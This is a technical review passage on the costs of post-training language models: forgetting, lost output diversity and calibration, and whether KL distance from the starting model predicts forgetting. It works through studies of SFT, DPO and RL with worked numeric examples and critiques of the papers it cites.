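Re-prompting has worked better for variety, which preference tuning tends to reduce. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters favour typical text even when it is no better. If the reward includes a bonus of $b\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for typicality, the RLHF solution becomes

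$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{b}{\beta},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reward for real quality. Take four equally good jokes to which the starting model gives probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With $\gamma=5$ these become about 79%, 19%, 2.5% and 0.08%. The order is unchanged, but the rarest joke has almost vanished.

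Their remedy is to ask the model for, say, five jokes with their probabilities. This recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. On a scale where 100 means that responses have nothing in common, jokes from a range of commercial and open models averaged 30.0 with an ordinary request and 62.5 with this one. Asking for five jokes without probabilities already gave 58.8, so the probabilities added little for jokes, though they helped more with poems and stories.

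The recovery is only partial, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a similar limit for stories. Instruction-tuned models still wrote much less diverse stories than their base models, whether they received an ordinary request, brainstormed ideas first or wrote several stories in one go. The models may have lost some of their diversity, or nobody may have found the prompt that recovers it.

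Relearning can restore abilities that no prompt brings back, but it changes the weights, so it may teach the ability again. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using facts that the model could not work out from one another. The problem remains for translation and reading comprehension, where practice on half of the questions also improves the skill needed for the other half.

Fast relearning may mean that the knowledge was intact, or only that the weights were still close enough to a good solution for training to find it again quickly. Suppose the loss on the old task is $\tfrac12 d^2$, where $d$ is the distance of the weights from a good solution, and each training step halves $d$. A model that starts at a distance of 1 gets within 0.01 of the solution in 7 steps. A model that starts at a distance of 8 has a loss 64 times as high but needs only 10 steps.

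Comparison with a model that never had an ability helps to tell whether the ability is hidden or lost. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, made this comparison using small image classifiers trained to forget certain images. In many of these classifiers, further training on other images almost completely restored performance on the forgotten ones. The same training did not help a model that had never seen those images, so the classifiers must have kept some information about them. Recovery was also easier the closer the weights had stayed to the original, which suggests that intact knowledge and nearby weights may often be the same thing. For a large language model, the equivalent control would mean repeating pretraining without teaching the ability, which is rarely affordable.

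### An ability that nobody can call up

Knowing that the weights could still produce a translation doesn't help someone who needs one. A language model gives almost any text some probability above zero, so what it could produce in principle means very little. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a useful concept for this objection, a model's "accessible support", which is the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling and search. They use it to ask what post-training adds to a model, but it applies just as well to what post-training takes away. The model can still produce the rarest joke in the example above, but a user would need about 1,300 attempts on average to see it once.

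By that standard, the size of the loss depends on who is using the model and what they can change. A developer who finds a prompt that restores an ability can build it into the product. The extra text still takes compute to generate, but that is a tax only in the broad sense. People who use a model through a company's interface usually can't retrain it or edit its weights, so an ability that only those methods can restore is lost to them. Many of them also won't know that the model ever had a particular ability, so they will have no reason to look for a prompt that restores it.

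## The view that the tax is small, mixed or a gain

Tuning may hide some abilities, but it can also bring out ones that the starting model had and rarely used. Benchmark scores then rise, and the tax is negative. Researchers at Anthropic reported such gains in 2021 and 2022, though only in their larger models.

### Early results on model size

Askell and colleagues tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs, with and without their prompt of example conversations. Small models wrote clearly worse code with the prompt, while the 13B and 52B models wrote better code with it. The small tax on Lambada was about the same at every size. The prompt did not change the models' weights, and they warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

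In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TriviaQA and the easy and hard versions of ARC. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF raised the average for the 13B and 52B models but lowered it for small models, a drop they called a severe alignment tax. With worked examples, the two largest models did about as well after RLHF as before. TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, was the only test on which the large models did not improve.

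The large models improved only when the prompt had no examples, so RLHF probably made existing abilities easier to reach and added little new ability. The coding results fit this explanation. RLHF raised the 52B model's HumanEval score even though the feedback contained almost no code, but a model without RLHF scored slightly higher still when the prompt included a couple of coding examples.

The effect of size is uncertain. The conversations behind the feedback came mostly from 52B models, so the training data suited large models better than small ones. Bai and colleagues also listed the possible answers in multiple-choice questions, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Even at 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT lost a lot on reading comprehension and translation when no pretraining text was mixed into RLHF. Bai and colleagues did not test either ability.

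### Counting questions lost and gained

All of these results are averages, and an average stays the same if a model forgets one fact and learns another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models question by question. It defines "forgetting" as the share of questions a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it, and "backward transfer" as the share that went from incorrect to correct. The change in accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting.

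On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Wrong guesses then outnumber lucky ones by $k-1$ to 1, so a model with accuracy $a$ owes $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of its score to luck. If $b$ is the accuracy after training, the expected share of questions that change from a lucky answer to a wrong one is

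$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b).$$

The same share is expected to change by luck in the other direction. They subtract this share from both forgetting and backward transfer, and set any negative result to zero.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, because the model loses 18% of the questions and gains 8%. The formula attributes $0.2\times0.3/3=2\%$ to chance in each direction, which leaves 16% forgotten and 6% gained. The difference is still 10 points. By the same assumptions, luck accounted for 6.7 points of the original 80%, so the model really knew 73.3% of the answers and has lost over a fifth of them. (The paper has its own illustration, in which a 10% raw loss shrinks to "about 6%", but its formula gives 8%.)

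The correction for guessing is probably too small. It multiplies the share of lucky guesses by the error rate over all questions, but a model that guessed at a question before training will often guess again afterwards, and will then be wrong three times in four. If a model with 80% accuracy is unchanged by training but guesses afresh each time, 5% of its answers will change from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. The formula removes only 1.3 points from each 5%. The error seems modest in practice, at least for strong models. INTELLECT-2, a 32B model that its training apparently left almost unchanged, showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer after the correction. Harmon and colleagues also found much the same pattern when they counted only the changes that held up across repeated runs.

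### Where the losses and gains fell

Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. They used 12 public benchmarks by the paper's main count (an appendix lists 18), split into close to 100 smaller tests. They call forgetting low if it is below 10% and moderate if it is between 10% and 20%.

The comparison closest to preference tuning is between a base model and its developer's released chat model, which covers SFT and preference tuning together. Each cell gives the percentage of questions forgotten, then the percentage gained, both corrected for chance.

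| Group of tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 15.0 / 7.5 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 7.6 / 9.8 |
| Logic | 8.4 / 14.6 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 10.9 / 17.0 |
| Mathematics | 4.2 / 19.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
| All tests | 8.2 / 11.0 | 6.7 / 8.2 | 10.8 / 11.4 |

In the last row for Llama, the overall score rose by only 0.6 points, but the model got wrong more than a tenth of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Someone who had checked the base model on particular legal or medical questions could therefore not assume that the chat model would answer them correctly.

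The losses in "culture" come from just two tests, one on sports and one on recommending films. History, religion and law come under liberal arts, where gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The "knowledge" group is also mixed, since it includes a test of counting objects. So the large losses are real changes in behaviour on a few tests, but they are weak evidence that tuning erodes cultural knowledge in general.

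Larger models usually forgot less. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, total forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion, and in the versions specialized for code it fell from 13.0% to 8.4%. One exception was the knowledge group, where the 14B chat model forgot 23.4% and the 3B model only 6.8%, partly because the larger model had scored much higher to begin with.

Training for reasoning produced the biggest gains. QwQ-32B, trained from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, gained 54.8% of free-response maths questions and forgot 1.1%. Across all tests it gained 10.3% and forgot 5.4%. Models trained on a narrow range of data did much worse. OpenMath2, an 8B model tuned on maths problems, forgot 28.8% overall and gained 4.2%. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in these reasoning models, and they suspect that the range of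 the training data matters more. The finished models they compared differed in many ways at once, so the comparison can't settle this.

They also found that merging a model with its predecessor did not reliably reduce forgetting, whereas Lin and colleagues had found that weight averaging was one of the best remedies for the tax. The size of the weight change may explain the difference. Merging failed for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose weights had changed by 87% relative to the originals, and for OpenThinker3-7B, whose weights had changed by about 20%. The merged OpenThinker3 often repeated words without reaching an answer. Merging helped slightly with OpenThinker-7B, whose weights had changed by 1.8%. An ordinary round of preference tuning is probably closer to the last case.

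### How the test format can create or hide a tax

Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples because, without the examples, they saw large losses that were mostly spurious. A model trained further on code might answer a question about a US president correctly and then go on to write a program, or it might put the right answer in a variable and print it. The software that collected the answers could not find the right one, so the question counted as forgotten. Tuned models had similar problems. Some gave a number when the test required a letter, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages. When the researchers used another language model to pick out the answers, the Qwen model's apparent losses shrank, but the overall pattern across models stayed the same.

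Changes in answer format can also hide a tax. Suppose a base model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, but the scoring software recognizes only 60 of those answers because of their format. After tuning, the model answers 70 correctly, all in a format the software recognizes. The benchmark score rises by 10 points, although the model answers 5 fewer questions correctly.

Some of the maths gains in the table may have a related cause. On MMLU, which supplies most of the tests in the mathematics group, base models had to answer straight away, while tuned models could write out their reasoning first. Part of the 15 to 20% gain therefore comes from writing out the reasoning. Users of the chat model do benefit from this, but it doesn't mean that tuning taught the model any mathematics.

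Using the same prompt for both models does not fully solve the problem, because tuning can change how much the wording matters. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and RLHF-tuned versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and finds that the tuned version's answers depend more on the phrasing. Testing with a single wording of each question is therefore less reliable for the tuned model than for the base model.

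### Losses that accuracy does not show

Even a fair accuracy test measures only part of what tuning changes. A tuned model can get as many answers right as before but be worse at indicating which ones to trust.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of base and chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave 38 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, and the chat version gave 596. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 points to 26. In the other four pairs, confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points, a larger tax than most benchmarks show, although the prompt format changed along with the weights.

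To separate the two, they tested three of the chat models without the chat template, the standard markup that divides a conversation into turns. These are the numbers of confident errors, though some differ from the main comparison.

| Model | Base | Chat model, no template | Chat model, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

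The template seems to contribute at least as much as the changed weights to the increase in confident errors. Without the template, the increase was only 15% to 51% as large as with it. The weights clearly matter, since confident errors without the template were still at least four times as common as in the base models, but these results don't really support Huang, Li and colleagues' conclusion that the weights are responsible for most of the increase. People who use a chat model always get the template, so they face the full increase.

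Prolonged preference tuning can make overconfidence worse. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so training keeps widening it. A Mistral-7B chat model began with 1,615 confident errors and made 1,630 after one pass of DPO. Eight passes raised the number to 2,409 and lowered accuracy to 43.8%, from 47.6% after the first pass. When the researchers capped the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and kept its accuracy. Eight passes is a lot, so most of the overconfidence in released chat models probably has other causes.

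Benchmarks may be one cause of poor calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding confident guesses. The damage may be repairable. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further SFT restored good calibration in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had been through reinforcement learning. Base models are not always well calibrated either. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that they are well calibrated when they answer maths questions immediately but underconfident when they reason first.

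A test with one answer per question also cannot measure variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7B version of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy from every stage of training. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. The figures below are changes in variety, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

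| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The effect of DPO depended heavily on the training before it. In the Think version, SFT on the output of just two other models had already removed most of the variety, so DPO could remove little more. This may explain why *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) finds no collapse, and sometimes an increase, in the number of meaningfully different responses when preference tuning starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) argues that even base models converge on similar responses under certain prompts, and that tuning only amplifies this tendency.

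Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, where losing it does no harm, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses alone. On IFEval, 83% of the drop remained, so the model had narrowed its range of good responses. On MBPP, a set of coding problems, only 38% remained. Creative writing is harder to judge. A language model used as a judge preferred the fully tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the variety of those stories had fallen by 63%. The tuned models would score much higher on a quality benchmark, but they might be worse for a reader who wanted several different stories.

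The size of the loss in variety also depends on how variety is measured. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that ten answers to a TruthfulQA question fell into an average of 9.3 distinct groups for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 3.6 for the chat version. That experiment grouped answers by shared word pairs, so two answers that made the same point in different words could count as distinct. Karouzos and colleagues found that the tuned Olmo models' answers converged in meaning while their wording stayed varied or became more varied, so a measure of word overlap would miss much of that loss.

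Changes in style can go unnoticed for the same reason. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data, using SFT, DPO or both. They measured length, hedging and formatting alongside accuracy, refusals, tool use and behaviour over several turns. After training on legal data, an 80B Qwen3 model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval. Its score for robustness across languages fell by 16.4%, and its score for verbosity by 4.3%. An evaluation limited to MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have missed both declines.

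Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift as forgetting, but acknowledge that what is harmful depends on the use. A lawyer may well prefer answers of a different length from a general chatbot's default, but a drop in robustness across languages is harder to defend. In their experiments, SFT caused the most drift, while DPO caused less and, when applied after SFT, recovered some of what SFT had lost. Unlike Bai and colleagues and Harmon and colleagues, they found no consistent advantage for larger models.

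## Does distance from the starting model determine what is forgotten?

Many remedies for forgetting keep a model close to its starting point. If closeness protects old abilities, a developer could estimate forgetting from how far the model has moved, without testing every ability it might have lost. The best-known proposal of this kind measures this distance only on the new task. Its evidence comes from reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, and several studies from 2026 found evidence against its stronger versions.

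### A law of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They compared SFT with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared how each method traded off performance on the new task against performance on six older tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval.

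With GRPO, scores on the older tests hardly changed as the new skill improved, but with SFT they fell, most sharply after training on maths. The SFT models were trained on solutions from other models (DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry), so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data source.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best they found was

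$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. In the language models, a quadratic curve in this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.71).

Testing rival explanations required far more training runs, so they switched to a small image network that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone. The fit between KL divergence and forgetting had an R² of 0.96, or 0.93 with the divergence taken in the other direction. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, even when the researchers weighted the changes by Fisher information, much as EWC does. They also checked the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes few weights.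 Many weights did stay the same, but only because the 16-bit number format rounded small updates away. With 32-bit numbers, nearly all the weights changed and performance was identical.

The network was shown a picture of a digit and could name any digit that was also odd or also even, so for a 4 it could answer 0 or 8. Many different distributions of answers were therefore fully accurate, and with only ten possible outputs, the researchers could calculate which of them was closest to the starting network's. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the answers of a network trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. In this small setting, forgetting depended on the distribution of answers the network learned, not on the training algorithm.

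### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Suppose a model has two correct answers to a question, A and B, and one wrong answer, C.

| Model | A | B | C | KL(new‖start), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nearest fully correct model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Model that imitates labels that always give B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

Reinforcement learning samples from the model and reinforces the correct samples. Among these, A still appears three times as often as B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding the wrong answers gives the nearest fully correct distribution, and that under idealized conditions repeated updates converge to it. SFT moves the model toward its labels, which a person or another model may have written without regard to what this model would have produced.

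The idealized conditions require training to fit the surviving answers almost exactly before sampling again, which ordinary gradient steps do not do. If training adjusts a separate score for each answer, A's score at first rises three times as fast as B's, because the model produces A three times as often. The ratio of A to B then rises above 3:1. A model that ended up always giving A would have lost B, even though it would be 0.51 nats from the starting model, still much closer than the imitator.

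The table puts the new model first when measuring distance, as the theory of reinforcement learning does, whereas the forgetting law puts the starting model first. With the starting model first, both fully correct models are infinitely far away, because they never give C. Real models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. If C keeps a probability of 1% in both cases, and A also keeps 1% in the imitator, the distances become 0.43 and 2.74 nats, so the order is the same as in the table.

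GRPO also differs from SFT in making wrong answers less likely, and an experiment on the chemistry questions separated this effect from that of on-policy data. Reinforcement learning that used only correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own current answers.

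### Forward and reverse KL

*Retaining by Doing* also attributes the effect to on-policy data, but it uses KL divergence to measure the distance from the model in training to an ideal target $\pi^*$, whereas the forgetting law measures the distance to the starting model. SFT minimizes the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, which is large when the model gives a low probability to something likely under the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which is large when the model produces things that are unlikely under the target. For reinforcement learning, the target is the starting model reweighted by reward.

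In a simulation that used one bell curve for the old behaviour and another for the new, whether forward or reverse KL forgot less depended on whether the model had one curve or two. A model with one curve had to leave the old behaviour to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new behaviour had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. This fits what one might expect of SFT, which uses forward KL and so pushes a model to cover everything in its target. Reverse KL forgot less when the model had two curves, one of them already over the old behaviour. Forward KL took probability away from that curve, which lost 0.12 of its overlap, while reverse KL moved the other curve to the new behaviour and left the old one almost intact. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new behaviour was further away.

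Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let $w$ be the share of probability a model gives to the old behaviour. Suppose that the old and new behaviours do not overlap and that the model already represents both perfectly, so only $w$ can change. The loss from SFT on new data alone is then

$$\log\frac{1}{1-w},$$

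which is lowest at $w=0$. The old behaviour vanishes even though the model had a perfect copy of it. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training examples are old ones, the loss becomes, apart from a constant,

$$-\lambda\log w-(1-\lambda)\log(1-w),$$

which is lowest at $w=\lambda$. Replaying 5% old examples therefore holds the old behaviour at 5%, even if it started at 75%. ($\lambda$ is a share of the new training mix, not of the original data.)

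For reverse KL the corresponding term is

$$w\log\frac{w}{\alpha}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the old behaviour in the target. The minimum is at $w=\alpha$, so the old behaviour survives without replay. Replay can still help by preventing bad luck in sampling. If the old behaviour has a probability of 1%, a batch of 64 samples will miss it altogether about 53% of the time, and an update from such a batch resembles training on the new behaviour alone. Replay with suitable weights keeps the average update the same but ensures that old examples keep appearing.

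The theorem on reverse KL assumes much of what it explains, because the old behaviour survives only if the target includes it. A KL penalty adds the old behaviour to the target, but Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and *Retaining by Doing* reports that removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. The mixture also treats all behaviours as sharing one pool of probability, whereas a language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so making a maths answer more likely doesn't directly make a translation less likely. The mixture fits best when tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt, and is less useful when tuning damages the model's ability to do the task.

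### How fresh the data must be

*Retaining by Doing* shows a large gap between the two kinds of training. SFT used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each cell gives the points gained on the new task, then the average points lost on other tasks (a negative loss is an improvement). Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

| Starting model and new task | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
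| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT also caused little or no forgetting in tests on Qwen models when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. The model learned as much this way as it did from SFT on the larger model's answers. But when the starting model wrote all the answers once, before training, SFT still caused a great deal of forgetting.

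That failure is a problem for the theory in *RL's Razor*. The starting model's own correct answers follow exactly the nearest fully correct distribution, the 75:25 mix in the example, so training on them should have worked almost as well as training on the oracle labels. Yet when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on them for MMLU, its divergence from the starting model reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO, and it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3. Training repeatedly on at most five samples per prompt probably pushed the model well past the distribution they came from, so that distribution's closeness to the starting model did not help.

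The large divergence fits the forgetting law, and GRPO had both the smaller divergence and the smaller loss in every comparison. The pattern did not hold within SFT, where training on answers from the 70B model moved the same Llama model further on MMLU (48.4) but led to a smaller loss elsewhere (28.9 points). Across all the runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, perhaps partly because different tasks were pooled. SFT on Countdown moved the Llama model by about 800 to 1,250, many times further than on MMLU, but the model lost fewer points.

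### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only examples of good answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples for on-policy training, with one model as both teacher and student. The student generates an answer from the question alone. The teacher also receives a demonstration, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

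On tool use, showing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the demonstrations raised its accuracy from 42% to 100%. This prompted model, which served as the teacher, was 0.68 nats from the starting model, while a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations was 1.26 nats away. The method taught one model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn without losing the earlier skills. In theory, the loss should be reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice. The direction of the divergence may therefore matter less than where the training answers came from.

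Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had less success in *Denser ≠ Better* with a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), whose teacher sees a correct solution or feedback. They trained models from the Qwen3-4B and Olmo-3-7B families on maths, science, tool use and coding in sequence. With a frozen teacher, SDPO raised one model's score on competition maths from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, it had fallen to 34.4%, and the tool use score had dropped to 9.9%, from 48.9% before any training. When the teacher's weights followed the student's quickly, the model collapsed after the third task and scored close to zero. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

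Wang and colleagues explain that a teacher that has seen one solution favours it even when others are just as good. In the three-answer example, a teacher shown a solution ending in B moves the student entirely to B, 1.39 nats further than necessary. They prove that this excess equals the divergence between the teacher's distribution and the distribution nearest the starting model with the same success rate. On-policy data is therefore not enough to keep a model close to its starting point, because the loss also determines which distribution the model is trained towards.

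The proof assumes the forgetting law that links extra distance to extra forgetting, so it does not test that link. The learning rate listed for SDPO is also ten times as high as GRPO's, which is a simpler explanation for at least some of the damage.

In their experiments, SDPO on a single domain mostly raised scores on tests very similar to the training data and on very different ones, while the largest drops came on tests in between. Scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, fell after training on any of the four domains. A single measure of distance from the starting model might predict the total amount of forgetting, but it could not predict that GPQA was the test most at risk.

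### Measuring distance on the old tasks

An alternative is to measure how much the model has changed on the old tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue for this after training Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets to reduce the chance that the models had seen the material in pretraining. These are the results, in percent, for the 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 59.5 on the general benchmarks before training.

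| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average at the end | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| Their method, CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT here too, but the model trained with GRPO still lost about 11 points on the tasks it had learned and 6 on the general benchmarks. The near-zero losses in earlier studies evidently do not occur with every sequence of tasks.

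The case for measuring on old tasks rests on a bound:

$$|\text{change in old score}|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

$B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token between the old and new models, measured on old prompts and the old model's responses. If the model hardly changes on those responses, its score on the old task cannot change much. Divergence on the new task does not limit the change in that score unless the tasks are similar. A model might change a great deal on chart questions because it has learned a new answer format, with no effect on anything else.

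The guarantee limits forgetting when divergence is small, but a large divergence need not mean forgetting, since a model can reword all its answers and still get them right. The bound is also loose. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens and scores from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.00002 per token allows the score to drop by 0.1, and a divergence of 0.002 per token allows any drop. Measuring divergence on old tasks also requires old data, and the main attraction of the forgetting law is that it needs none.

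CPO avoids storing old data by penalizing further movement in the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It kept the divergence on old tasks well below GSPO's. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final average of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. Luo and colleagues also tried GRPO's usual KL penalty, measured on the current task. They report that it did not reliably help across model sizes, but for the 4B model it reduced forgetting on earlier tasks from 10.9 to 6.5 points with little harm to learning.

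One study suggests that even divergence on old tasks can be an unreliable guide to forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, using either reinforcement learning or SFT, and identified the attention heads that mattered for answering them. About 68% of the heads that mattered in the starting model remained in use after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT. The model trained with reinforcement learning also did better on older tests, although its outputs on those tests had diverged further from the starting model's.

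This does not contradict Luo and colleagues' bound, which allows a large divergence without forgetting. It also does not test the forgetting law, which concerns divergence on the new task. The evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from one model and from the heads used for the new task. Reinforcement learning also began from the SFT model, so the comparison was between SFT alone and SFT followed by more training. *RL's Razor* reports a similar internal difference without that complication. On a measure where 1 means no change, the model's representations of Wikipedia paragraphs scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

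### Losses during reinforcement learning

Even if reinforcement learning leaves a model's other abilities intact, it can undo some of its own gains on the skill being trained. Shen and colleagues compared each problem's current success rate during training with the best it had reached so far. With GRPO on competition maths, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 28.2 points when measured at each problem's best success rate, but had lost 17.5 of them by the end, for a net gain of 10.7. When they replayed earlier correct answers, the model gained 22.1 points and lost only 4.5, for a net gain of 17.6.

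GRPO learns only from prompts where some sampled answers are right and others wrong. Once the model always solves a problem, that problem stops contributing to training, and updates for other problems can make the model worse at solving it. If the success rate then falls so low that every sample is wrong, the problem again contributes nothing and the model cannot recover. On one set of arithmetic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B stalled at 31.8% with ordinary training and reached 58.6% with replay. This failure to recover resembles the sampling failure that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe, except that here the missing samples are correct answers.

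To isolate the cause, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order led to greater losses in all six combinations of model and task. On coding, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. Both orders used the same answers, so the changing mix of data during training can cause forgetting by itself.

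Staying near the starting model is a poor way to prevent this kind of loss, because the starting model lacked many of the lost skills. Shen and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not reliably prevent the losses and also limited how much the model learned.

### The law in preference tuning

When SFT and reinforcement learning reach similar skill on the same new task, the method that moves the model further usually forgets more. That makes divergence on the new task a cheap warning sign, but "law" is too strong a word for it. It does not rank versions of SFT reliably, and it cannot say which abilities are at risk. The best evidence that distance *causes* forgetting comes from a small image network. As *RL's Razor* acknowledges, nobody has yet explained how a change on the new task would disrupt old abilities. (A total over the whole response also hides where in the response the change occurred.)

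None of these experiments tested the law on ordinary preference tuning. They all trained on tasks with correct answers or expert demonstrations, and none used a reward learned from human preferences. *RL's Razor* used SimPO, a preference-tuning loss, but applied it to right and wrong answers to chemistry questions.

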